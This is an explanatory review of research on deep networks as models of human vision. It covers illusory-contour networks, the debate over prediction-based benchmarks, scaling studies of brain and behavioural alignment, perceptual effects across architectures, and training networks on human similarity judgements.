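When two sets of thin parallel lines meet out of step, people see a sharp boundary along the line ends, although average brightness is the same on both sides. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, built a network called ICPNet to detect such boundaries. They trained it on ordinary handwritten digits and tested it on digits visible only through this illusion. People name these digits correctly more than 94% of the time. VGG16, two ResNets, two transformers and two other recent networks mostly stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, though all recognised ordinary digits.

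ICPNet has four stages that represent successive areas of the visual cortex, and each stage sends feedback to the one before it. It also has filters of several sizes at the input and an attention mechanism that combines feedback with incoming signals, and it is also trained to detect the edges of the digits. Zhang and colleagues added these parts one after another. The table shows the percentage of illusory digits named correctly at different line spacings in pixels, averaged over four line orientations.

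| Network | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters only | 23 | 17 | 32 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| + filter sizes based on visual areas | 24 | 36 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| + feedback | 27 | 43 | 28 | 25 | 16 | 27 |
| + several filter sizes at the input | 17 | 98 | 24 | 89 | 12 | 83 |
| + attention | 26 | 99 | 37 | 97 | 18 | 97 |
| + edge detection (full ICPNet) | 74 | 99 | 46 | 96 | 35 | 88 |
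| People | 98 | – | 97 | – | – | – |

Feedback, the part with the strongest support from brain research, helped only modestly. The new input filters produced the largest improvement, but only when the lines were 6, 10 or 14 pixels apart. Zhang and colleagues attribute the uneven results to a perceptual bias in the network and note that how people perceive the illusion also depends on the distance between lines.

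A simpler explanation may be that the network's input filters move in steps of 2 pixels. If the lines inside the digit are shifted by half the line spacing relative to those outside, the shift is 3, 5 or 7 pixels at the spacings where the network did well, and 2, 4 or 6 where it did badly. An odd shift puts one set of lines on odd rows and the other on even rows, so the filters respond differently to the two regions. The network could then recognise the digit without detecting a contour. Shifting the lines by other amounts would test this.

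The edge-detection goal gives better evidence of contour perception, because it raised accuracy at 4, 8 and 12 pixels, where this shortcut would not work. It also comes closest to building in the answer, since a pretrained edge detector supplies the targets. Its success depended on how heavily it was weighted in training. At a distance of 4 pixels, the full network scored 74% with a weight of 0.01, but 46% with 0.004 and 15% with 0.04. The network did less well on illusory pictures of clothing, naming 44% at 4 pixels, although it named 94% of ordinary ones. A high score in a single condition can mislead. Swin, one of the transformers, named 96% of the digits made from one set of diagonal lines but performed near chance in almost all other conditions.

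Zhang and colleagues designed ICPNet for illusory contours and tested it on nothing else. They describe earlier work by Lotter and colleagues on PredNet, which learns the more general task of predicting video but responds to illusory contours too. When PredNet processed a Kanizsa square, a figure suggested only by its corners, its units behaved over time much like cells in the early visual cortex of macaques. PredNet also predicts motion in the rotating snakes picture, although the rotation only partly matches what people see. It was not trained to produce either effect, so it is better evidence than ICPNet for a constraint that applies to more than one illusion.

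## Do larger models and more data remove the failures?

The networks with built-in constraints are small by current standards. If a larger network trained on enough pictures came to perceive as people do, such constraints would be unnecessary. For detection and masking, the evidence so far is against this, since Cai and colleagues found that an encoder's size did not predict how human-like it was. But most research on scale has instead measured how well networks predict the errors people make in naming objects, or the activity of brain cells.

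### The argument over prediction

Researchers often call deep networks the best available models of human vision because these networks name objects more accurately than other models and best predict people's errors and the brain's responses to pictures. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) disagreed, arguing that a network can predict these well while relying on quite different features of a picture from those people use, and that current networks explain almost no findings from psychology.

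Some researchers object to what they call prediction-based experiments, in which the pictures vary in many ways at once and each model gets one overall score. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one property and compares the results. Brain-Score uses recordings from monkeys that saw objects in many sizes, positions and orientations, but it averages over all of them, so the score can't show how a network handles size. It also averages over photographs and line drawings, although comparing the two would show how much a network relies on shape.

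A network can predict brain responses well through the wrong mechanism when features are correlated in the images. Suppose a brain cell responds only to shape and a network unit responds only to texture. If shape and texture have a correlation of 0.8 across a set of photographs, the unit's responses will correlate with the cell's at 0.8. Altering the photographs so that shape and texture are unrelated would reduce that correlation to zero.

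Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agreed that networks often use the wrong features but attributed this to how they are trained. Their online game, ClickMe, asked players to teach a network to recognise objects by marking the important parts of a photograph. The players covered about a quarter of ImageNet and largely agreed with one another, marking the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars. A vision transformer used the grass to recognise a hare. Adding the players' markings to the training made networks rely on more human-like features. Linsley and Serre concluded that standard architectures can learn these features, but that the usual data and training goals don't encourage it.

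Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, also wanted to keep deep networks but train them on tasks closer to those vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled movements.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied that they had never proposed abandoning deep networks and also supported changing the training. They objected to the demand that any serious model of vision must work on photographs. An older model called JIM recognises only simple line drawings, yet it shares people's sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together. Current networks lack this sensitivity, even after training designed to teach it.

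Few people on either side deny the failures, but the two sides disagree about whether better training will remove them and what would count as evidence that it had. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post on the debate, argues that agreement with data supports a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. A benchmark on which a texture-based unit can score 0.8 does not meet that standard as a test for shape.

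### Early signs that more data helps

The main early support for the idea that scale helps came from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), which compared people and networks on pictures altered in many ways. Networks trained on very large collections behaved more like people than ordinary ImageNet networks did. In the exchange over the "Deep problems" article, Wichmann and colleagues pointed to a transformer trained on four billion images that did much better on such behavioural tests.

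Later results show that the success was only partial. ViT-22B, a very large transformer, has a strong shape bias, but its errors match people's slightly less well than those of OpenCLIP, a much smaller network. Published networks also tend to differ in architecture, training goal and data all at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scale.

### Six hundred networks trained for comparison

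In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks from scratch to vary model size and training data separately. The networks came from six architecture families and were trained on ImageNet, ecoset, or subsets of them with as few as one image per category.

They took their tests from Brain-Score. For the brain, they fitted a linear formula to predict the responses of cells in four visual areas of monkeys from a network's responses, then checked its predictions on pictures left out of the fit. The areas ran from the primary visual cortex to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage that helps to recognise objects. For behaviour, they compared the networks' confusions between objects with those of primates. Each score is a fraction of the highest possible score.

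If C is the computing work spent on training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the curves they fitted are

behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

brain = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

| Operations spent on training | Behaviour score | Brain score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.48 |

On these curves, the match with behaviour keeps improving, while the match with the brain has almost stopped improving. By the formula, a behavioural score of 0.9 would still take roughly 10³² operations, about a hundred billion times the 10²¹ in the table. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

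Adding training images helped more than enlarging the network. According to the fitted curve, the best use of ten times the computing power is about five times as much data and a network twice as large. The kind of image also mattered. Networks trained only on scenes did worse than the curve predicted for their amount of data, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

The benefit of scale was smallest for the primary visual cortex and its neighbour V2, and grew towards the inferior temporal cortex and behaviour. This fits the finding that larger encoders are no better at low-level tests, because explanations of masking and contrast sensitivity usually start with the eye and the early visual cortex.

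Architecture mattered most when data were scarce. Convolutional networks such as ResNet matched the brain fairly well even before training, whereas transformers needed many pictures to catch up. With enough data, all the families reached a similar level. Like the constraint in the regression example, the built-in structure of a convolutional network reduced the number of examples the model needed, but it did not raise the level at which the brain score stopped improving.

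### A plateau or a decline?

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, reach a gloomier conclusion, that the most accurate networks are becoming worse models of vision. They compared accuracy on ImageNet with three measures of similarity to primates:

| Measure | Network at the turning point |
|---|---|
| Activity of cells in the inferior temporal cortex (Brain-Score) | A recurrent convolutional network |
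| Activity of such cells while monkeys looked at different parts of a photograph | TResNet, a faster version of ResNet |
| The parts of photographs that ClickMe players marked as important | An adversarially trained ResNet50 |

On all three measures, similarity rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell. On Brain-Score, similarity peaked at an ImageNet accuracy of about 70%, where the best network explained about half of the variation in the cells' responses.

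Linsley and colleagues tested about 370 networks from a public library against the recordings from monkeys looking around a photograph. Of these networks, 111 named objects as accurately as people and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the inferior temporal cortex no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy or more training data matched the brain better. Among the more accurate ones, the number of weights or layers, the training data and the type of architecture did not explain the differences.

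The downward trend lines are weaker evidence than the comparison of EVA-02 with MobileNetV3. Linsley and colleagues drew the lines through networks on the "Pareto frontier", which normally means those that no other network beats on both accuracy and similarity. On such a frontier, similarity always falls as accuracy rises, because a network that another beats on both is excluded. A line through these networks would slope down even if the similarity of typical networks had levelled off rather than fallen.

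Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended the earlier study to eight sets of recordings, which included electrodes in monkeys' brains, human brain scans, and electrical and magnetic signals measured outside the head. The networks' similarity to the recordings levelled off in all eight, with no general decline. The researchers fitted curves to their own networks, and published networks left out of the fit followed the same curves. DINOv2 and CLIP, for example, ended up at similar levels despite large differences in size and training data.

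The two groups agree that increasing scale no longer improves predictions of the brain much. They disagree about whether very high accuracy makes those predictions worse, and the answer may depend on which highly accurate networks are sampled.

### What a plateau can mean

Scores also stop rising when a test can't measure further improvement. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a network's similarity to a brain with the similarity between two individual brains. For example, if noise in the recordings allows a maximum score of 1, one monkey's responses predict another's with a score of 0.55, and a network scores 0.5, then the network has reached half of the possible score but 91% of the score between monkeys. On common tests of the inferior temporal cortex and of human brain scans, the best networks reach about 90%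 of the similarity between individuals. The paper concludes that the field needs new tests more than it needs small gains on the old ones.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that, with linear prediction, the best networks matched human brain scans at least as well as other people's brains did in almost every visual area. Several very different networks tied for first place in most areas, so the ranking couldn't distinguish them.

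Part of the reason may be that the linear read-out is so flexible. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) used controlled comparisons among 224 networks to study which factors might make networks resemble the brain. Many of the networks predicted brain activity about equally well, although their internal responses clearly differed. Conwell and colleagues suspect that the usual methods of linking networks to brains adapt too easily to whatever features they are given.

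The linear read-outs in the 2026 study by Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf had 230 million adjustable parameters on average. Fitting them to more recordings raised the scores more than any change to the networks did.

Brain scores may also depend on only a small part of what a network computes. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared response patterns in networks with different architectures, goals and training data. They found a set of patterns that nearly all networks learn, and these were the most similar to human brain activity. Each network could be reduced to fewer than ten of them with little effect on its similarity to the brain. A network could therefore get masking wrong in its remaining responses with almost no drop in its brain score.

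Whether larger networks appear to do better can depend on which layer researchers use. In *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026), researchers tried to identify which picture a person was looking at from electrical brain signals. Larger networks were no more useful than smaller ones when the researchers matched the signals to the final layer, but they were more useful when the researchers used the best intermediate layer. The final layers of large networks seem to keep the meaning of a picture and discard much of its visual detail.

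### Perceptual effects across architectures and data

Perceptual effects are a stricter test than brain activity. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (Rajesh, Jacob and Arun, 2024) extended the earlier tests by Jacob and colleagues to 32 networks and 15 effects. It compared 14 architectures trained on ImageNet; two convolutional networks and a transformer, each trained on objects, scenes or faces; and different training methods. Architecture made the most difference and training method the least.

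Several results help to explain earlier failures:

- Weber's law for line length appeared in most convolutional networks trained on ImageNet but in no transformer. A transformer trained on scenes or faces did show it, so the architecture allows the effect but ImageNet photographs don't teach it.
- Plain vision transformers came close to the human preference for large shapes over the small shapes that form them, and convolutional networks did not. Jacob and colleagues had blamed the many kinds of dog in ImageNet for the lack of this preference. But the transformers learned from the same dogs, and convolutional networks trained on scenes lacked the preference too, so the architecture is a more likely cause.
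- Networks trained on faces again showed the Thatcher effect, while convolutional networks trained on faces or scenes lost the effects of occlusion that some object-trained ones had.

The ranking by Rajesh and colleagues includes six pairs of networks, each pair a smaller and a larger version of one design, though they did not set out to study size. The table lists how many effects each network showed in the human direction.

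| Design | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG (16 and 19 layers) | 7 | 6 |
| ResNet (50 and 101 layers) | 8 | 9 |
| ConvNeXt (base and large) | 7 | 8 |
| Swin transformer (base and large) | 5 | 9 |
| DeiT transformer (base and large) | 8 | 8 |
| Plain vision transformer (base and large) | 6 | 6 |

Across six pairs of smaller and larger networks, the larger one showed more effects in three pairs, the same number in two and fewer in one. No network showed more than ten of the effects. The ordinary ResNet50 showed eight, while the VOneNet version, which has a simulated visual cortex at the front, showed five. These counts are based only on the direction of each effect, so even a very weak effect is included.

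Vision-language models also don't improve steadily with size. *KidVis* (2026) tested whether such models have the basic visual abilities of a six-year-old. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 8-billion-parameter version did best and the 30-billion-parameter one did worse. The InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-Next families gained very little from large increases in size. *KidVis* suggests that a stronger language component reasons too much about simple visual tasks and invents plausible details that aren't in the picture.

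### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about scale arises because studies measure different things. Training on more data makes networks' errors in naming objects more like people's, partly because the networks name objects more accurately. Prediction of brain responses improves with scale and then levels off, perhaps because the tests can't detect further improvement. Larger models do not consistently reproduce perceptual effects better, and which effects appear depends on the architecture and the kind of picture.

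These studies also varied the training data in different ways. Gokce and Schrimpf changed the number of pictures, while Rajesh and colleagues compared different kinds of collections. So architecture could matter most among networks trained on ImageNet, as Rajesh and colleagues found, while its influence on brain scores fades as the number of pictures grows. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which training data and goals often mattered more than architecture for similarity to brains and behaviour, but that work did not measure perceptual effects.

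Gokce and Schrimpf have released 600 networks that differ in size and number of training pictures but otherwise share most of their training. Testing them on detection, masking and cross-masking would show directly whether scale improves low-level vision. Collecting more photographs of the same kind should help little if they contain too few examples of an effect, as Martinez-Garcia and colleagues suspect for cross-masking in rated photographs.

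Linsley, Feng and Serre expect more from training networks on moving, three-dimensional scenes like those an infant explores, with goals closer to those of animals. Earlier attempts with video from head-mounted cameras brought little benefit, but Linsley and Serre think the video collections may have been too small. Lu and colleagues sharply raised shape bias with a training schedule modelled on infant vision that changed only the quality and order of ordinary photographs, so some of the benefit may not require new footage.

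### Training on human judgements

Researchers can train networks on what people report instead of waiting for human-like vision to emerge. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this with an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least.

Human answers are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted a large existing network to imitate a small set of them. This "teacher" network's answers matched people's on 61.7% of new trials. Because people disagree with each other, the most any model could reach is about 66.7%. The teacher then labelled a huge number of triplets of ImageNet photographs, and other networks were trained to reproduce the probabilities it gave each answer. If the teacher gives the three possible answers probabilities of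 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a network that gives each a third has a loss of 0.30, and one that gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.03.

The researchers tested the networks on a new set of human judgements at three levels. The table shows how often the networks gave the answer that most people gave.

| Type of judgement | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
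| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest improvement was for broad categories. Before the training, one transformer's responses to lizards resembled its responses to some plants and fruits, because of their similar texture, colour or background. Afterwards they resembled its responses to other animals. As with the image ratings, the networks could agree with people more than people agreed with each other.

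Scale alone had not produced this structure. Google's large multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision networks did before the extra training, and clearly worse than those networks did after it. Networks trained on ecoset, whose categories reflect everyday human experience, did poorly. The extra training also improved results on 32 of 40 tests in which a network had to learn categories from one example each, and it raised accuracy on a set of misleading photographs by up to 9.5 percentage points.

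Training on brain recordings has helped much less so far. When Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf trained a small vision transformer this way, its average brain score rose from 0.529 to 0.535 and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Recordings from late visual areas helped more than those from early ones. Training on the ClickMe markings, which Linsley and colleagues call harmonisation, improved predictions of the inferior temporal cortex and made networks' responses to adversarial attacks more human-like.

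Muttenthaler and colleagues trained their networks to recognise which things are alike in meaning, and did not test contrast sensitivity or masking. Their training may not help with either, because a network that treats a lizard and a fish as similar has to give less weight to colour and texture. But the same method could train a large network on any number of striped patches, labelled by a formula such as castleCSF or by a model fitted to measured masking thresholds. Vila-Tomás and colleagues have shown on a small scale that an unconstrained network can acquire human-like filters by copying a model that has them.
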